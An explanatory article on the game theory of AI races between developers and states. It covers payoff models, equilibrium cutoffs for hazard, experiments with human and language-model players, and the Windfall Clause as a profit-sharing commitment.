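# Rewarding cooperation over racing among AI developers and states

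## Why AI developers and states race, and what a reward would change

In an AI race, companies or states develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can, even if that makes it less safe, because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Many people at these companies say they would go slower if their rivals did. Under various proposals to reward going slower, developers would share extreme profits, governments would subsidise caution or fine developers that rush, and countries that accept safety rules would get chips or models that other countries would not.

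*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Companies answer to courts and regulators, at least in principle, but rival governments have no authority above them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists competitive pressure between states as one reason domestic regulation may not be enough.

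In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development, arguing that no laboratory could step back alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as the classic prisoner's dilemma, which needs a different remedy from a plain lack of trust.

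### The problem between companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start from the fact that care takes time and money. A developer that tests its systems thoroughly, studies their social effects and sometimes abandons a product could have spent the same resources on speed. Arriving first may bring patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware and talent. If one company cuts its safety work to move up a place, its rivals can expect to rank lower, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. If they do, the companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products.

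Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race in the same way. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which already make an unsafe drug company pay for much of the harm it does. These pressures are weaker with AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators struggle to. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

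The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues grant that late entrants often do better, partly by free-riding on the leader's research. By cooperation, they mean keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level while competing as hard as ever on everything else. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth that the 2026 petitioners had in mind, requires much more, and a company that did it alone would presumably lose more.

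### Two payoff tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell in the table below shows A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both slowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by this ordering of payoffs. The temptation to defect alone (T, 5 here) exceeds the reward for joint cooperation (R, 3), which exceeds the punishment for joint defection (P, 1), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (S, 0). Defecting here means breaking a cooperative arrangement, or never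 joining it, while others keep to it.

Trust does not help in this game, because if A were certain that B would slow down, A would have even more to gain by racing.

Now suppose a government pays 3 to each developer, on condition that both slow down.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Changing R alone turns the game into what game theorists call an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. A developer that expects its rival to slow now does best by slowing, but one that expects its rival to race still does best by racing. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria (outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing only its own move), joint cooperation and joint defection. Wikipedia's *Stag hunt* notes that the prisoner's dilemma has only joint defection. A penalty that cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 would also have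 turned the first table into an assurance game.

How much trust is enough? Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will slow down. In the letters above, Askell and colleagues' condition for A to cooperate is

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

When R is larger than T, the condition becomes p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). With the government's payment, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2, so A slows if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow too. In the original prisoner's dilemma, no probability satisfies the condition.

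The terms of the payment matter as much as its size. Suppose the government paid 3 to any developer that slowed, whatever its rival did. If the rival slowed, A would get 6 by slowing and 5 by racing. If the rival raced, A would get 3 by slowing and 1 by racing. Slowing would be better for A either way, so A would not need to trust its rival. But the government might pay one developer to slow down while the other kept racing.

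Another possibility is that developers simply prefer to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. If only one plays safe, that player gets 0.6 and the other gets 2.4. These payoffs make each round a Deadlock game, in which neither player wants to cooperate. But each unsafe player also builds up a risk of ruin over the whole race. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 in total, while two who always play unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Playing safe together therefore becomes the better deal once the risk of ruin passes about 13%. Below that, the players have no use for help with coordination. Much of the dispute over whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma is therefore about how dangerous the technology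 is.

For states, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a US–Chinese race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) is an assurance game. Such a race risks war, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so each side should prefer mutual restraint. Verification (checks by someone other than the party making the promise) could then be enough to sustain restraint without changing the payoffs, because each side would see the other defect and could respond. The paper adds that the checks could be far from perfect, because mutual racing is so much worse than mutual restraint.

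That last step looks too quick. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would leave a state that holds back alone at its rival's mercy. Changing the 0 in the second table to −9 raises the trust A needs from 50% to about 91%. The required trust falls again only if racing together is nearly as bad as losing. They have reasons to think it is, but a government confident in its own engineers may not be persuaded. In their own example, a state races because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China builds one if it abstains. It would hold back if inspections convinced it that the 20% was really 5%.

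### What a proposal can change

The prize for being first goes into T. Fines and taxes on the winner make it smaller.

The loser's share, S, is what a developer gets if it slows and its rival wins. Developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose have less motive to put speed before safety, as Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 in a passage quoted in the 2018 post *Shaping economic incentives for collaborative AGI*. One agreement can change both the prize and the loser's share. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma a lone winner gives half of its 5 to the loser. Slowing then yields 3 if the rival slows and 2.5 if it races, while racing yields 2.5 and 1 in the same cases. Slowing is now better whatever the rival does, without any outside money. But the winner has to pay after it has won, when it may be very hard to compel.

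Shared risk lowers T and P, the payoffs from racing, because a large enough disaster would also harm the winner. In the formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it ends both firms' profits. No sensible proposal would raise the risk to discourage racing, but better evidence can change what developers believe about it. The cost of slowing down, in lost revenue or idle computing power, reduces R and S, the payoffs from slowing down, and a subsidy can offset it.

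How well each side can observe the other affects p. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal too much about a state's defences. Katzke and Futerman think this trade-off is mild for superintelligence because the data centres involved would be huge and easy to spot. They concede that compliance would be harder to check if training were spread over many sites or algorithms became much more efficient.

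### Public goods and club goods

Economists classify goods by whether an owner can exclude others from them and whether one person's use leaves less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can fence it off and every barrel burned leaves less for others. Ocean fish stocks also run down, but nobody can fence them off. A satellite network is a club good because its operator can shut people out, but an extra user takes nothing from the others. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good for the same reasons.

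Rivals invest too little in safety measures that benefit them all. Say a measure costs 10 and spares each of five developers 4 in expected losses. It is worth 20 to the group, but whoever pays for it gets back only 4, so each developer waits for another to pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that even a company that wants to keep up its safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement.

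There are exceptions. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state may gain enough from a public good to provide it alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to safety work that gives so little competitive edge that rivals can share it, much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information. Such sharing has limits, because some safety techniques also make models more capable, and a developer that publishes them helps its competitors. Slowing down would clearly put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

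The reward for joining an agreement has to be something members can withhold from outsiders, such as money, chips, models or market access. A safer world cannot be the reward, because those who stay out get it too. In this debate "club good" covers everything on that list, although money and chips don't meet economists' stricter definition, which requires that one member's use not leave less for another. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) applies the idea to a proposed international safety laboratory, which would publish its safety findings for everyone but let member states own its commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply.

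In discussions of AI, "public good" can mean lower risk for everyone, but it can also mean public-benefit AI, which is built, funded or deployed for aims such as health or education and is available to more than those who can pay. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studies this second meaning for the United Nations University. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, distinguishes it from openness, which concerns a system's licence rather than who benefits. He adds that no AI system has yet won formal recognition under the existing standard for digital public goods.

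A developer can keep a promise to benefit the public while ignoring a promise not to race, or the reverse. It could give a medical model to every clinic in the world and still race, or it could pace its research carefully and sell the results only to banks. The two aims sometimes conflict. The Asian Development Bank's foreword to the same study warns that full openness about training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) may invite misuse, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls "AI for Good" the broad foundation for consensus on AI safety, but every government can endorse that aim without slowing AI development. Public-benefit commitments do affect racing when they shrink the winner's prize or raise the loser's share. However,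 a benefit that everyone receives regardless of conduct gives no one a reason to join.

### Six questions for any commitment

Whether a pledge or proposal changes the payoffs depends on its terms, and six questions bring them out.

1. Whom does it bind? If only one developer signs, its rivals can race exactly as before.
2. What must they do, and how does anyone measure it? "Slow down" might mean less computing power, fewer releases or a ceiling on test scores. Askell and colleagues warn that an unclear agreement may leave no bright line between keeping it and breaking it.
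3. When does the duty begin? It may start at signature, or only after some event, such as a matching promise from a rival or profits above a threshold that no company has reached.
4. Who checks? A developer's report on itself does little to raise a suspicious rival's p.
5. What does a complier gain, and could it have had the same thing without complying?
6. What does a defector lose?

Askell and colleagues' comparison of two American self-regulation schemes suggests how much the last question can matter. Most observers rate the nuclear operators' scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, as more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care. This may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

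## When profit-seeking developers would choose to slow down

A developer may have reason to slow down even if nobody rewards it for doing so. A disaster that shut down the AI industry would end the profits of the company that caused it, so even a company that cares only about money should give up something to avoid one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh work out how dangerous AI would have to be for this motive to be enough to slow developers down.

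### A race that can ruin both firms

The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing at full speed), and its capability is the running total of its past speeds. Safety, which covers technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow as the gap between capability and safety widens. After a disaster, neither firm ever earns anything again.

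Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

Here α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Development costs nothing. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together, at the rate α − β if both race. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must be larger than α − β, or a risk-free race would be infinitely valuable.

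If both firms move at speed g instead, they stay exactly level with safety. Their profits then grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is above safety. For two firms that start level with safety, the value of all future profits, per unit of current profit, is

- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and
- 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm may not be around to collect.

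If α − β = 0.04, g = 0.5 and r = 0.10, with time in years, joint racing makes profits grow by about 4% a year and joint pacing by about 2%. Pacing is then worth 12.5 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times if the hazard is 0.01, or about 1% a year, but only 11.1 times if it is 0.03. Racing is worth more than pacing when the hazard is below 0.02, the point at which the annual risk offsets racing's two extra percentage points of growth.

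### When racing stops being an equilibrium

These figures compare joint payoffs, meaning what each firm earns if both do the same thing. They don't show whether a firm would stick to pacing if it could gain by breaking away, or whether it would keep racing against a rival that races. For that, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on where the two firms and safety currently stand. They find two cutoffs for the hazard, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. (If the hazard isn't constant, they use the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same.)

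The upper cutoff depends on α itself and not just on α − β. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.04, the cutoffs are 0.02 and 0.04.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 12.5 | racing only |
| 0.03 | 11.1 | 12.5 | racing and pacing |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 12.5 | pacing only |

The lower cutoff is 0.02, the same value at which joint racing and joint pacing have equal payoffs. A firm that races from the safety line is never behind, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm therefore gains by leaving a pacing arrangement.

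The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm that is level with safety and slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the firm drops from full speed to g, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard λ until the rival catches up. When λ is larger than (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival will race on afterwards, so always racing is no longer a best response to a rival that always races.

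The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. If one firm's progress did not hurt the other, there would be no middle range, and the firms would race or pace, whichever was better for both.

The 4% growth in the example is modest for a booming industry. If joint racing raised profits by 40% a year (and investors discounted the future heavily enough for the model to make sense), the lower cutoff would be a hazard of 0.2, or roughly an 18% chance of ruin each year. Profit alone would then restrain only firms that thought their own work was extremely dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that firms that also cared about harm to other people would pace in more cases. The firms in their model also know the hazard and the exact state of safety, which no real developer does.

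### Why the middle range is an assurance game

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, and here the shared risk is enough to create it without anyone paying the firms.

Slowing down does not guarantee a firm the better outcome, because the result also depends on what its rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a rapidly growing hazard, in which one firm is level with safety and its rival is slightly behind. If both firms race at once, the leader gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate. Suppose the leader instead paces until the rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins in, the leader gets 0.3396. If the rival starts pacing too, their formulas give the leader about 0.370.

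So the leader loses about 1.5% if its restraint fails and gains about 7% if it works. It should try restraint if it thinks the rival has more than a 17% chance of joining in, compared with 50% in the earlier example of an assurance game. But the leader can't learn much by watching the rival, because even a cooperative rival would race until it caught up.

Once both firms are pacing, a threat can help keep them there. Under a "grim trigger", each firm paces until either one races, and then races forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works whenever each firm would always get at least as much from pacing as from racing. The threat is credible without a court or regulator to enforce it, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

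The two lower ranges therefore call for different remedies. In the middle range, reassuring each firm about its rival may be enough. In the lowest range, each firm is right to think that racing is in its interest, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine or a subsidy, or convince the firms that the danger is greater than they think.

### The cost of starting late

All this assumes that the firms' capabilities start level with safety. If capabilities are already ahead, a pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the firms' existing systems stay risky until safety catches up. Whether the firms would still wait depends on how long that takes. In the running example, with a hazard of 0.03, two tied firms prefer waiting to racing only if safety catches up in less than about 2.6 years. With a hazard of 0.05, the limit rises to about 5.9 years.

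Past that point, the two firms keep racing, although they would have slowed down if they had started from a better position. An arrangement that would have suited both firms early on may therefore suit neither after a few more years of racing.

This result depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from July, assumes that the risk comes from developing new technology and not from having it. Stopping development then ends the danger immediately, while profits from existing products continue. The July version might be more realistic for a developer worried about what happens during training, while the September version, where a pause is worth less, better fits concerns about misuse of models already on the market.

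### Hidden capabilities

In the model so far, each firm can see what its rival has built. Real developers often have more capable systems in-house than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and releasing it. During the lag, the new capability is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk.

A firm that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can race for a time L before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L. If the rival responds by racing at full speed, it never catches up, so the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. A longer detection lag gives a bigger lead and so a stronger temptation to cheat.

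If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing, however short the lag. At or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag, found by comparing the value of cheating with the value of pacing. In the running example, with a hazard of 0.03, the maximum is about 8.2 years, which hardly seems like a constraint. With a hazard of 0.021, just above the lower cutoff, it is less than eight months. The 8.2-year limit is also partly due to slow growth. If profits, discounting and risk all moved ten times as fast, it would be about ten months. Secrecy therefore matters most in fast-moving industries and where pacing is only slightly better than racing.

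Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. They mention METR, which tests the capabilities and risks of AI models. A developer might gain from admitting such evaluators, because rivals have less reason to race if they can see that the developer is slowing down.

*Racing to Ruin* gives a more mixed picture. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, neither firm may ever want to stop first, and disaster becomes certain. Faster news removes that outcome, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. The paper also considers the possibility that the rival is irrational and will never stop. When firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can at first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop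 early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough, so a partly effective inspection scheme could be worse than none in this model.

Even perfect monitoring does not make competitors as careful as a single owner. At one setting in *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist would stop at a capability of about 1.9, but two competing firms that monitored each other perfectly could continue to about 3.5.

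### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), suggests the opposite. In that model, teams racing to build the first powerful AI are safest when they know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own.

In the model, each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 that it can't change later. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, and if it doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone. Capability decides most races when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting corners on safety when μ is small. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if a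 rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has little reason to cut safety slightly, because the gap between the teams is probably too large for that to matter. But a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals the gap between the two teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

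If enmity is low and skill matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if two teams know both capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own, and 50% if they know neither. Adding teams can also raise the risk. In the first example, five teams that know no one's capability would face a 60% chance of disaster, while two would face none.

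Information is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model but useful in Fudenberg and Koh's, mostly because of timing. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can catch a rival cutting corners and respond, and no team can promise to be careful only if the others are. Fudenberg and Koh note that questions of observability do not arise in a static model. In their own models, firms act over time and learn about rivals while they can still respond.

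The two models also differ in what developers learn about their rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so they can judge how much they could gain by taking risks. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns whether its rival has stopped. The older model also allows only one winner, so a team that is narrowly behind gets nothing, while a firm that is behind in *Racing to Ruin* keeps earning profits.

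The two results are therefore compatible. Developers may be safer if they know that their rivals are keeping to an agreed pace but don't know how close the race is. It may be hard to reveal one without the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms judge a rival's speed by looking at its capability. If an evaluator published a rival's test scores, they would show that the rival had not sped up, but also that it was only a month behind. Perhaps the evaluator could report only whether each company had stayed below an agreed ceiling.

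### People in a simulated race

All of these models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested real people in a race with the payoffs already described. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each as a company, and could see their opponent's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

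In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

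The researchers paid participants £2 for taking part and a bonus of £2 for every 100 units, capped at £5. Winning the race was therefore worth £2, and an unsafe choice earned about 3 pence more per round than a safe one.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices | Expected units if both always play unsafe | Expected units if both always play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 | 59 |
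| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 | 59 |

The shares of unsafe choices exclude the first round. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, and it didn't. They added the 10% treatment after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Players in that group played less safely than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

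At 90%, a winner who had played unsafe as often as the average player faced about a 51% chance of losing everything. Simple theory would have predicted less unsafe play, because the only equilibrium at 90% in the researchers' four-strategy version of the game is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players imitated their opponents. In the simplest regression that includes the opponent's last move, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. This fits the idea that players respond to each other's conduct, but it also means that visible recklessness can spread.

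The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the estimated relationship reverses, with leaders more likely to take risks. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

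### Language models in the same race

Both researchers also took part in a repeat of the two-player race with AI systems as the players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, several of them small, cheap versions. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

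Individual models were also much more uniform than people. Human players showed all eleven of the study's typical patterns of play, while every Claude Opus 5 race followed one of two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

Such players may not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one also raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An average over such players therefore mostly reflects which model the researchers chose and how they described its role.

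In further races run by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, so risk did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. This is poor evidence against Armstrong and colleagues, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

### What games with small stakes can show

An experiment of this kind can show that people depart from a theory's predictions even when they know all the rules. It can also compare two versions of a race that differ in only one respect, which nobody can do with real companies. If a rule against secrecy failed to change behaviour even in a simple game, its supporters would need to explain why they expect it to work in a real race.

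The experiment can't show how likely AI companies are to race. A participant with £2 at stake may gamble out of boredom. A company has investors, lawyers and staff who may resign, and it may stand to gain or lose billions. Larger stakes could make it more careful or more aggressive, and the experiment can't show which. Companies can also talk to each other, sign contracts and lobby for regulation, which the players couldn't. Above all, no game can measure the real hazard of advanced AI, and that hazard determines which of Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges developers are in.

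Even the effect of competition on the participants is unknown, since everyone had a rival and no group developed alone. A reckless winner lost its own earnings but its opponent lost nothing, so the players had no shared disaster to avoid, and a shared disaster is the only source of restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A closer test would wipe out both players' earnings whenever either one caused a disaster. It would also let some pairs see each other's choices immediately and others only several rounds later.

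## The Windfall Clause: sharing extreme profits

Developers could weaken their motive to race by promising, before anyone has won, to give away some of the winner's profits. Nick Bostrom suggested such a promise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as one way to apply what he called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. A company might keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and divide anything above it equally among everyone on Earth. Bostrom thought signing would cost a company almost nothing because its profits were so unlikely ever to reach the ceiling.

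In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out how such a promise could become a binding contract. They worried mainly about mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth, and treated racing as a side issue. OpenAI was one of their funders.

### What a company would owe

The company would sign a contract with a "distributor", an organisation that would spend the money for the common good. The company's annual payment would depend on its pre-tax profits as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this to a fixed sum because a trillion dollars might be an unremarkable profit in a much larger economy. Their illustrative rates work like income tax bands. The last column shows what a company with profits of 2% of world output would owe.

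| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in this band | Owed, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1–10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 10–100% | 50% | 0% |
| Total | | 0.209% |

If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, a little over 10% of its profits. A company with profits equal to 1% of world output would owe less than 1% of its profits, and one with profits equal to 10% of world output would owe about 18%.

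When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, and the researchers found no company in history whose profits had passed 1%. The second band requires small payments to get signatories used to paying and to make it harder for them to claim later that they never meant to be bound.

Anyone could check the amount owed from the company's accounts and a published estimate of world output. But the contract requires only payment, so a signatory could develop AI as fast as it liked.

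### How far sharing weakens the race

In the original prisoner's dilemma, having the winner give half its prize to the loser removed the motive to race. The Windfall Clause would also reduce the winner's prize, but the money would go to the world at large. A losing developer would gain only if it received a share or cared about the causes the money funded.

The illustrative rates are also rather low for discouraging a race. In that game, a developer got 5 by racing alone and 3 if both developers slowed down. If developers who slow down earn too little to owe anything, the lone racer would have to give away more than 40% of its payoff before slowing down with its rival became the better choice. Under the illustrative rates, a company gives away 40% only when its profits reach about 32% of world output. If its profits are 2% of world output, the racer's payoff falls only to about 4.5, which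 is still more than 3. Steeper rates would weaken the motive to race further, and in some models it disappears once the loser's share is large enough.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic. They add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which enmity (here e) measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, and they introduce two numbers:

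- t, the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and
- d, how bad firms think it is for the prize to go to the clause's causes, again compared with a disaster.

If the race ends safely, the winner's payoff is 1 − td and a loser's is (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d). The firms then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − t) / (1 − td),

which is lower than e as long as t is above 0 and d is below 1.

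When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by this enmity, capped at 1. If e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, its safety level without a clause is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If d is 0.25 and the winner has to give away half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.29 and the safety level rises to 0.7. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.61, even after accounting for what it would give away. If the winner had to give away two-thirds, the race would be completely safe and the leader's expected payoff would be 0.83.

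This depends on developers placing some value on the donations. A company that cared only about its own money would value a donated prize no more than a destroyed one, so d would be 1 and the formula would give the original e. The clause would then not make the race any safer, because the company would have the same reasons to cut corners even though the sums at stake were smaller.

### When firms would join, and when they would want to leave

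Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed. A firm then risks nothing by signing first, and it should sign if it would be better off with everyone in the clause than with no clause. But any single developer can block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

Suppose two firms must decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead, with e at 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, each can expect a payoff of about 0.58. If both promise to give away the entire prize, neither has any reason to cut safety, and each gets 1 − d, so they should sign if d is below about 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and the expected payoff without a clause falls to about 0.33. Firms are then willing to give up more to make the race safe, and should sign if d is below 0.67. At that limit, they would accept the clause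 even though they would prefer that a rival won and kept the money.

Bova and colleagues say that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the Windfall Clause once they knew who was ahead, because even the leader can usually find a version it prefers to having no clause.

This does not show that the leader would prefer the version it has already signed. In the two-firm example with d at 0.25, a leader that has promised the whole prize gets 0.75. It would get more without the clause whenever it is ahead by more than 0.375, which happens about 66% of the time. If it is ahead by 0.5 or more, it would be perfectly safe anyway, so it gets nothing in return for the money it gives up.

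A leader ahead by 0.4 would do best by pledging 25%, which would still make the race completely safe. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the leader would want weaker terms, and they leave renegotiation to future research. In their model, at least, weaker terms of this kind would leave less money for good causes without making the race more dangerous.

The model does not cover what happens after the race, when the temptation is greater. By then the winner has its profits, and sharing them can't make the race any safer. A believable promise therefore needs a contract that a court will enforce against one of the richest companies in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such a company might bribe or threaten officials, or outspend its opponents in court. They suggest giving distributors a stake in the company, having the company pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI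 that would help the company in litigation. These measures might still not be enough.

### Could directors sign?

Directors must act in the company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. Delaware courts usually defer to directors on donations but require gifts to be reasonable. The courts use the federal tax deduction for corporate gifts as a guide, which is capped at 10% of taxable income. A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would owe slightly more than that limit.

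O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to stock options, which may be reasonable pay for an executive even if the options later turn out to be worth billions. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost today of about $649 million, roughly 1.6 times what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

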